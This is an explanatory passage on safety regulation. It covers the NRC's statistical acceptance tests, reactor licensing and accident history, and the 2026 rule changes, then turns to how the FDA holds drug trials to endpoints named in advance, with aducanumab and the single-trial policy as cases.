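Suppose exactly 95% of a plant's possible cases fall below the limit. One random run then has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. The chance that two runs both do is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the chance that n runs all do is 0.95 to the power n. For 58 runs this is 0.051, and for 59 it is 0.0485, the first value under 5%. If fewer than 95% of cases were below the limit, the chance would be even smaller. So if 59 runs all stay below the limit, the company can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible cases do.

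The method needs 59 runs whether ten inputs are uncertain or a hundred, and regardless of how the temperatures are distributed. This makes it practical for large models. The same arithmetic gives a minimum sample size for other pass-or-fail tests, including tests of AI models.

Plants with only a modest margin often fail the test. If 99% of a plant's cases are below the limit, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure. A company that expects trouble can plan 93 runs instead and allow one to exceed the limit, which gives the same confidence. But it has to choose the number of runs before it sees any results. If it could run another 59 after a failure, a borderline plant would pass about 9.5% of the time, nearly double the intended rate.

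The 95% also covers only random variation in the inputs that engineers know they are unsure about. If the program leaves out an important physical process, all 59 runs will share the mistake. The result also takes the accident as given, so it doesn't account for how likely the pipe is to break or whether the operators will leave the pumps running.

### Old limits and newer research

*Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (NRC, 2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found ways for cladding to become brittle that the 1974 text did not cover. NRC staff sent the commissioners a final draft in March 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024, according to NRC (2025). Between those dates, Ralph Meyer petitioned the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the number of ruptured fuel rods. The NRC denied his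 petition in July 2025. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, the agency explained that it had also denied two petitions from Mark Leyse, who argued that experiments on bundles of fuel rods cast doubt on the temperature limit and the approved models.

Regulations that are hard to change protect the public when a company wants a higher limit because its plant has just failed the current one. Here, that difficulty also delayed a correction for more than a decade after the regulator had called for it. The July 2026 proposal would take account of the research, but only for companies that choose its alternative set of rules.

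### Checking that the plant matches the paper

A safety calculation describes a design, but builders can depart from it. The older US licensing process dealt with this by requiring a permit to build and later a licence to operate. A company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant and then have to argue about whether it was acceptable. The NRC created the combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to settle most of these arguments before construction begins.

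The licence includes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each entry has a promise about the design, a way of checking it and a result that counts as a pass. For a pressurised pipe, the check might be to fill it with water at high pressure, and the pass might require a report concluding that the results meet the engineering code. The NRC must find that all the acceptance criteria are met before the company may load fuel. Opponents can ask for a hearing at that point, but they have to show that the company has missed or will miss a criterion, and they cannot challenge the criterion itself.

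Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first US reactors to go through the whole process. The NRC licensed them in February 2012, with more than 800 ITAAC for each unit. Southern Nuclear later had many of these merged, which left about 400 for Unit 3. For each one, it did the work, kept the evidence and notified the NRC that the item was complete. NRC staff reviewed the notices and inspected a sample of the work. They made the required finding for Unit 3 in August 2022, and the unit entered commercial operation in July 2023. They made the finding for Unit 4 in July 2023, and it entered commercial operation in April 2024.

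In 2021 NRC inspectors reported that workers had installed some safety-related cables at Unit 3 too close together, so that one fire or fault might disable both a piece of equipment and its backup. Southern Nuclear had to redo the work.

But the licence kept changing. The NRC amended it more than 150 times during construction, often because builders had found that a detail of the approved design was impractical. One amendment concerned the gap that lets the reactor's main buildings and adjacent ones sway in an earthquake without colliding. The licence required a gap of at least four inches above ground level. Part of a wall at Unit 3 was built too close to the next building. In 2020 the company asked the NRC to accept a narrower gap there, with an analysis to show that the buildings would still not touch, and the NRC agreed.

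The NRC changed the text first and then applied it as written. It did so in public, with a technical justification, and outsiders could object. That is much better than an inspector recording three and a half inches as four. But the wall was already standing, so the NRC knew exactly which case the change would decide. One can defend the change because the four-inch requirement was a proxy for whether the buildings would collide, and the company could calculate that directly. A similar amendment would deserve much more suspicion if nobody could check the underlying harm.

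### Two accidents that broke the assumptions

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

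The emergency cooling started automatically. A gauge reading led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they reduced the flow. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

The leak was tiny compared with the double-ended rupture in the rule, and the emergency pumps could have coped with it. Designers had assumed that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive lesser ones, which was roughly true of the pumps but did not hold for the operators. The safety analysis covered equipment that fails by itself, but not operators who switch off working equipment because of misleading instrument readings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, criticised the industry and the NRC for concentrating on large breaks at the expense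 of smaller ones, which are far more common and leave more time for people to help or do harm.

At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, the designers had considered the right hazard, a tsunami, but underestimated its height. They first planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 metres, while the main buildings stood at an elevation of about 10 metres. It flooded the diesel generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

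The single-failure assumption offers little protection against a flood. Under this assumption, analysts consider what happens if one generator fails, because two are very unlikely to fail independently at the same moment. But a flood reaches every generator in the same basement, so their failures aren't independent.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a great earthquake off the coast of Fukushima could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study and left the defences as they were. The procedure for changing the design height was weak because new evidence did not require anyone to act by a given date.

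### Estimating what the list leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment starts from chains of events instead of a fixed list of accidents. Analysts estimate how often an event that could start an accident happens, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a leak occurs once in 1,000 years and each of two pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting. If the pumps fail independently, both fail after a leak about once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one flood or one maintenance mistake disables both, this happens about once in 900,000 years. Most of the risk then comes from the shared cause, which a separate check of each pump would miss.

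*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the method to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400, which estimated the chances of core damage, radiation release and deaths. They also report that the study had poor data on equipment reliability and overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing parts. The NRC distanced itself from the study in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak and involved human error, both of which the study had identified as important sources of risk. The study's overall risk estimates were unreliable, but its ranking of the dangers was more useful than the official list.

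In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that quantified acceptable risk. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. At the time about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal came to 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. Because analysts find deaths harder to estimate than damage to the plant, the NRC mostly uses a proxy goal of less than one instance of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

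The NRC uses the goals mainly to decide which rules are worth having. A plant does not lose its licence if an analyst's estimate exceeds a goal. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar role for risk thresholds in AI.

The NRC has also written rules for particular events that the original list left out. One requires plants to cope with a complete loss of alternating-current power for a set time, and another deals with a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. After Fukushima, the agency ordered plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, and in 2019 it turned the order into a permanent rule on beyond-design-basis events. The rule requires companies to have the equipment and plans to keep the fuel cool if a plant loses its power and its normal source of cooling water, whatever the cause.

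This is a sensible answer to the unimagined accident, but plants must protect the portable equipment only from natural hazards as severe as those in their original design basis. NRC staff had wanted to require protection from the higher floods and stronger earthquakes that some plants found when they reassessed their sites after 2011. The commissioners rejected this by three votes to two and left those hazards to case-by-case decisions. A flood larger than the designers expected could therefore disable both the permanent and the portable generators, unless the plant has chosen or agreed to do more than the rule requires.

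### The revisions of 2026

The loss-of-coolant rule applies to reactors that use a particular fuel in cladding made of named alloys. It does not fit a reactor cooled by molten salt, and the designer of such a plant has had to ask for many exemptions. Part 53, a new and optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Congress had asked for it in 2019, and the NRC finished more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Under Part 53, designers can use risk analysis to work out many of their own safety requirements. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

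President Trump pushed the agency further with Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025. It requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, including "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded in July 2026 with the proposal mentioned above.

Until now, the main licensing rules have had no general criterion for which events belong in the design basis. Applicants have mostly worked from a list in the NRC's review manual that suits large water-cooled reactors. The NRC now proposes to sort events by how often they are likely to start. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the cut-offs, which would be in guidance.

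| Frequency of the starting event, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design-basis event | Conservative methods, relying on safety-related equipment |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic methods, which may count other equipment that the event leaves working |
| Less than 1 in a million | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

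The NRC would replace a list with numerical cut-offs, whereas biosafety officials replaced theirs with a description of consequences. Numbers seem easier to apply as written. With roughly 94 reactors in the country, an event at the upper cut-off would happen at one of them about once a century, so the cut-off is not absurdly high or low. The agency would also estimate each frequency cautiously, using the top of the 95% confidence range, which makes an event harder to dismiss when the data are poor.

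The difficulty is that the thresholds apply to the event that starts an accident, not to the whole chain. At Three Mile Island the starting event, a loss of feedwater, was common and would clearly count as a design-basis event, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to analyse what happens when operators turn the cooling down. At Fukushima the classification would have depended on whose estimate of the tsunami was used. The advisory committee calls the approach viable but suggests adding criteria for consequences. It also points out that the NRC's special rules, such as the one on power loss, came from experience with water-cooled reactors and may miss the weaknesses of new designs.

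Under an optional alternative to section 50.46, the NRC would also treat the largest pipe breaks as beyond-design-basis events. The agency based the dividing line, called the transition break size, on an expert panel's estimates and chose it so that larger breaks should happen less than once in 100,000 years per reactor. A company would still have to show that the core stays coolable after the largest break, but it could use a realistic calculation with no margin for uncertainty and assume that grid power was available. The 2,200°F limit would move from the regulation into guidance, so a company with a good argument could use another figure without an exemption.

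The NRC has a reasonable case for this. The only pipe ruptures of this kind on record were in pipes less than two inches across, and cracks or leaks usually give warning. Engineers now spend much of their effort on a break that nobody has seen. The agency expects its whole package of changes to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. It would also require inspections of welds in the largest pipes, because its estimates depend on continued checks for cracks. Each plant would have to show that the general estimates apply to it.

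The drawback is that fixed limits become more negotiable. A separate part of the proposal would let companies suggest their own acceptance criteria in place of many existing ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the package as a whole but warns that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new vulnerabilities. It also warns that parts of the package may contradict each other because the NRC wrote so much so quickly.

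Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, oppose the regulatory changes as a whole. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing regulators to lower long-established safety standards without evidence for the replacements. They also think the executive order makes the NRC less independent, and that the public would face more risk from radiation for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

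The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. The principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" requires companies to reduce them even below the legal limit where they reasonably can. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle's wording but keep the specific exposure limits, which rest on the linear model, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026), however, lists "higher public dose and effluent thresholds" among the changes, so companies may gain some room on the numerical limits too.

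Guerra and Khlaaf's predictions were therefore partly right, though their explanation fits some of the changes better than others. The NRC did the original work on the transition break size almost 20 years ago, long before AI companies wanted reactors, and has since checked the estimates against newer operating data. But the agency acknowledges that some of the changes were not priorities before the order. Guerra and Khlaaf's worry about independence is harder to answer with engineering, because flexible criteria depend on reviewers with the knowledge and freedom to reject a weak argument.

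Those judges are losing people and time. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that a second NRC rule, published two weeks later, confines the advisory committee largely to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and ends its power to recommend a new regulation and get a response within 90 days. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the change was consistent with its mission. The second rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC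 receives significant objections by 17 December.

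## How are drug trials held to endpoints named before the data?

A large drug trial records many things about each patient, and a company that searches through all of them will often find one on which its drug did well. The FDA therefore expects the company to name the decisive measurement before anyone sees the results. Some people propose the FDA as a model for an AI regulator, and researchers have recently borrowed the drug companies' method of testing on people to find out whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory.

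As with seralutinib, the plan determines only whether the trial succeeded. FDA officials decide separately whether to approve the drug, and they have always had to use judgement in doing so.

### What the company decides in advance

In a typical trial, a computer assigns patients at random to the drug or to a placebo, so that the two groups are alike on average apart from the treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who is getting which. This matters most when the outcome depends on someone's opinion, such as how depressed a patient seems. Blinding also protects the plan, because people correcting errors in the data cannot tell whether a correction will favor the drug or the placebo.

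The primary endpoint has to be specific, such as "change in six-minute walking distance at week 24", because "walking distance" alone would let the company choose among several time points. A longer document, the statistical analysis plan, covers the remaining choices, such as which test to use and how to handle missing data. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), known as E9. Under E9, the company should complete the analysis plan before it learns who received the drug, and changing the primary endpoint after that is almost always unacceptable.

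The company also decides what risk of error to accept. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. A trial can also miss a drug that works. Its power is its chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if the drug has that effect, and companies usually aim for 80% or 90%.

Power determines how many patients a trial needs. To compare two averages at the 5% level with 80% power, each group needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² patients. Suppose walking distances have a standard deviation of 60 metres and the company wants to detect a gain of 20 metres. Then (60 ÷ 20)² is 9, so each group needs about 142 patients, or about 190 for 90% power. To detect a gain of 10 metres with 80% power, each group needs about 565, four times as many as for 20 metres. A trial that is too small will often miss a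 modest benefit, so a failed trial does not prove that a drug is useless.

### Why the endpoint has to come first

Suppose a drug does nothing, and the company measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten outcomes it is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. A company that picks its endpoint after seeing five results therefore has a false-positive rate of 23%. If it names one endpoint beforehand, the rate is 5%, because a lucky result on the other four no longer counts.

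In practice the figure is usually lower. Outcomes tend to go together; for example, patients who walk further also tend to breathe more easily. A standard test also splits its 5% evenly between differences that favour the drug and differences that favour the placebo. If only those favouring the drug count, five independent endpoints give about a 12% chance of a false positive. But a company without a plan can also choose among time points, subgroups and ways of treating dropouts, and each choice raises that chance.

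A company may have more than one primary endpoint if it tests each one more strictly. Five endpoints tested at 1% each have a combined false-positive rate of 4.9%. Alternatively, the company can test its endpoints in a fixed order, each at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. This stopping rule is usually why a trial that misses its primary endpoint, as PROSERA did, cannot claim an effect on its secondary ones.

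Even a precise endpoint can leave open an important choice, such as whether to count improvement from other medicines. In a hypothetical diabetes trial with 100 people in each group, anyone whose blood sugar stays high may take a rescue medicine. The new drug lowers blood sugar by one point in 90 patients, and the other ten improve by one point after taking the rescue medicine. On placebo, the 40 people who take the rescue medicine improve by one point, and the rest don't improve. The average improvement is 1.0 on the drug and 0.4 on placebo, a difference of 0.6. Without rescue medicine, the averages would have been 0.9 and 0, a difference of 0.9.

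Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The first is the effect of prescribing the drug when rescue medicine is available, and the second is the effect of the drug by itself. The second also relies on an assumption about how patients would have done without rescue medicine, which nobody observed. A company that could choose between the figures after the trial would have an obvious reason to prefer 0.9. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) deals with this problem using the estimand, an exact description of the effect that a trial is meant to estimate. An estimand names the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the way to handle events such as rescue medicine, and the summary figure that compares the groups.

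### Looking at the results early

If a drug is killing people, or saving them, somebody should find out before the trial ends. But every look at the results is another chance for luck to produce a success. If a company tests at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals, a useless drug has a 14% chance of passing at least once. (This is lower than the 23% for five separate endpoints because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.)

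Statisticians deal with this by setting stopping boundaries, which are stricter p-value thresholds for each look at the data, chosen to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The table compares two common sets.

| Look | p-value needed with no correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
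| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Total false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Many trials use O'Brien–Fleming-type stopping boundaries. These make it very hard to stop early, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would have been with no early looks at the data.

The people who run the trial should not see these interim results, because they might then recruit or treat patients differently. An independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews them instead and advises whether to continue the trial. In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping two of the drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors had been giving these drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did this, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

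A committee may also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to succeed. Statisticians calculate the trial's conditional power, which is its chance of success given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. The plan might set 20% as the level below which the committee should recommend stopping. Conditional power can depend heavily on the assumption, as Biogen discovered with aducanumab.

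### Public registration and agreements with the FDA

A company can quietly change a plan that no one else has seen. Since 2000, companies and researchers have been able to register their trials, along with the primary and secondary outcomes, in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry. Each entry is dated and earlier versions remain visible, so outsiders can see whether an outcome changed. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling the first patient.

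Registration shows what a company promised, but not whether the FDA considers it adequate. A company can ask for a Special Protocol Assessment, in which, according to FDA guidance, the two sides try to agree on the design and size of a trial that could support approval. Once the trial begins, the agreement can be changed only if both sides consent in writing or the head of the reviewing division determines that there is "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug", in the words of earlier FDA guidance. The issue must have come to light after testing began, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*.

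By 2018 the FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 special protocol assessment agreements, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. Companies still worry about losing an agreement, because that can happen after they have paid for the whole trial.

The FDA agreed to Amarin's ANCHOR trial of Vascepa, a purified fish oil. The primary endpoint was the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. This was a surrogate endpoint, a proxy for the benefit patients care about, because high triglycerides are associated with heart disease. The trial met its endpoint in 2011. By then, large trials of other drugs had begun to show that lowering triglycerides in people already taking statins did not prevent heart attacks. In October 2013 the FDA rescinded the agreement because it no longer accepted triglycerides as a surrogate for heart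 risk.

This was hard on Amarin, but the exception was in the text from the beginning and the agency had new evidence. Vascepa later reduced heart attacks and strokes in a trial that measured them directly, although critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo made the difference look larger. The FDA expanded its approved use in 2019. The fall in triglycerides was too small to explain the whole benefit, so the result doesn't make triglycerides a good surrogate. Before ANCHOR, Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) had already reported that Congress's next renewal of the process might play down the word "agreement".

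### Did registration make trials more honest?

The best-known evidence that it did comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked at large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded since 1970 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated every result with the same test, so looser statistical standards in the older papers cannot explain the fall.

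Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the earlier trials succeeded more often because researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful as their main result. They note that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose their main result afterward, about half of the later trials might have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

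This is suggestive, but registration and publication date coincide exactly, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, so a new treatment had less to add. NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and may have chosen questions where the answer was more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both possibilities and say they cannot establish causation.

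The study counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, which could be years after the trial began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when the registry opened to the public, so registration could not have fixed their endpoints at the start. It may still have stopped researchers from switching endpoints at the end.

The lists in the paper suggest that harder endpoints in the later trials, such as deaths instead of blood pressure, explain little of the difference in results. Roughly 14 of the early trials used deaths or events such as strokes as their primary outcome, and seven of those found a benefit. Of about 21 later trials with such outcomes, one found a benefit.

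Kaplan and Irvin's 8% is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covered 120 of them in many areas of medicine, and 33 (28%) found a significant benefit from the treatment on the primary outcome. That rate is about halfway between Kaplan and Irvin's rates for the two periods. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop in heart trials, but 55 trials are too few to show how much.

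### Do researchers report what they registered?

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They searched each article for the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began, taking these from a published protocol if possible and otherwise from a registry. This took one to seven hours per trial. They accepted any change that the article disclosed, because researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome.

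The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online.

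In their defense, *JAMA*'s editors told the team that mistakes in a registry were mainly the registry managers' responsibility. *NEJM*'s editors said that any interested reader could compare the documents, and that the journal lacked the space to report every secondary outcome. But the articles reported hundreds of outcomes that were not in the plans. In one dispute, *NEJM*'s editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment, and so thought a missing outcome had been reported.

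The editors of *Annals* made a more serious argument, that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" because the original outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. This is true, but the reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing allows changes if the article discloses and explains them. (NEJM denied that it had ever required authors to comply.) Goldacre and colleagues disclosed that they had added two outcomes at the end of their own study.

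*Annals* also said it had found nothing in the disputed articles that would change their conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues did not test this, and many of the discrepancies may have been harmless. The comparison between journals is also weak, because the *BMJ* contributed only three trials and *Annals* five. Still, the study gives good evidence that registration alone did not ensure that articles reported the endpoints named in advance, even at journals with large editorial staffs. The FDA is better able to check endpoints than a reader of these journals, because companies send it their protocols and individual patient data.

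### Aducanumab

Despite a clear plan and full access to the data, a dispute arose over aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed against Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In 2015 Biogen began two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 people in the early stages of the disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning.

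The plan included a futility check once about half the patients could have finished the trial. Biogen and its partner Eisai would stop both trials if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in each trial. The statisticians assumed the drug had the same effect in both trials, so they pooled the results to predict the remaining data. Both trials fell below the limit, and the companies stopped them in March 2019.

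More results had come in between the cut-off for that check and the announcement. When Biogen analysed the larger set, the two trials' results differed. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a 22% reduction (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo. The statisticians had applied the futility rule as written, but it wrongly assumed that the two trials would have similar results. If they had predicted each trial from its own results, EMERGE would not have met the rule, and both trials would have continued.

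In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would seek approval after all. It argued that ENGAGE had failed because fewer patients in that trial had received the full high dose. Partway through the trials, Biogen had raised the permitted dose for patients with a certain gene, and ENGAGE was further along than the other trial by then. Patients who joined after the change did better in ENGAGE too. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen looked for it after learning which trial had failed, and comparing only the later patients meant choosing a subgroup after the data were in.

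The FDA's reviewers disagreed. The clinical team found EMERGE persuasive and thought they could explain ENGAGE's result, while the agency's statistician thought the two trials together did not show that the drug worked. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, given the other evidence they had seen. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

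On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, but for a different reason. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease qualify through a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The surrogate here was amyloid on brain scans. A company must normally confirm the benefit in a later trial, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to do so.

The FDA acknowledged that the clinical results left uncertainty. Its officials argued that aducanumab had reduced amyloid in every trial, and more so at higher doses. They also argued that patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and that many would accept some uncertainty for the chance of a benefit. Accelerated approval exists for such situations. The agency was also free to reject its committee's advice.

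Critics replied that several earlier drugs had lowered amyloid without helping patients. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which usually caused no symptoms but could be dangerous. The FDA had also not asked the committee about using amyloid as a surrogate, and an official had said at the meeting that the agency was not doing so. Three committee members resigned.

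Later results gave the FDA's view of amyloid some support. In a 2022 trial, lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27%, meeting the trial's primary endpoint. But a surrogate that works for one drug can mislead for another. The heart drugs in CAST had also produced the intended change in their surrogate. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for aducanumab largely to people in trials. Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit, so whether it helps patients will probably never be clear.

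EMERGE met its endpoint and ENGAGE missed, and the FDA left both results as they were. Accelerated approval already existed, but the agency decided to accept amyloid as the surrogate only after it knew that the clinical evidence had not persuaded its advisers. It could have asked the committee about amyloid in November, before the vote. Critics would then have had less reason to suspect that the agency used the surrogate to get around the result.

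### One trial or two?

For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful trials before it approved a drug, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial with "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced that one trial would now be enough by default (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary, 2026). Confirmatory evidence could include laboratory work on how the drug works, animal studies or results from similar drugs.

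The practical change may be smaller than it sounds. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Prasad and Makary reply that defaults influence behavior, and that companies were unsure when the agency would accept one trial. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

They acknowledge that relying on one trial instead of two makes a false success more likely. If a drug does nothing, the chance is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two, because both trials would have to succeed by luck (0.025 × 0.025). They argue that modern companies rarely test inert substances, so the second trial is less useful than it was.

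This answer is better when more of the tested drugs are effective. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 are effective, in trials with 90% power. With one trial each, 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones succeed, so a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials each, 81 effective drugs succeed and fewer than one useless drug does. But if 500 are effective, one trial each gives 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so under 3% of the successes are false. The confirmatory evidence therefore has to show that a drug belongs to a group where success is already likely.

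Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its mechanism was well understood, and deaths from the disease fell dramatically once doctors began to use it. Aducanumab is a more awkward example. If its maker had run only EMERGE, it would have had a successful trial, with brain scans and a theory of the disease as confirmatory evidence. ENGAGE was the main reason for doubt. Prasad and Makary would still allow the FDA to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or its trial relies on a surrogate endpoint. But EMERGE measured patients' functioning directly, and a reviewer who believed the amyloid theory might have seen no need for another trial.

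*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner (*Makary Resigns as FDA Commissioner After 13 Months Via Screenshot*, Drug Topics, 2026). In July, Diamantas said that some of the policies Makary had published in journal articles were not official (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, RAPS).

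By then the one-trial policy had returned in a more regular form. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued in June for public comment, explains how companies can rely on one rigorous trial. The 2019 draft dealt with two trials first, while the new one begins with a single trial plus confirmatory evidence. A company that runs one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Reviewers must use their judgement to apply either standard. The draft is stricter about surrogates. It prefers endpoints that measure how patients feel, function or survive where feasible, and treats surrogates as an alternative, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised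 Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes.

### When officials disagree with their predecessors

The FDA can ask for a different trial design even when a company has followed its plan. The biotechnology company uniQure developed a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which surgeons deliver into the brain. It compared treated patients with records of similar people outside the trial, rather than with patients given sham surgery as a placebo. uniQure had received its initial guidance when Peter Marks, who favoured flexible designs for rare diseases, ran the relevant FDA centre. Makary and Prasad then insisted on a new trial with sham surgery, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*. Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, decided that the existing data were sufficient for a review,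 and uniQure applied for approval in September 2026.

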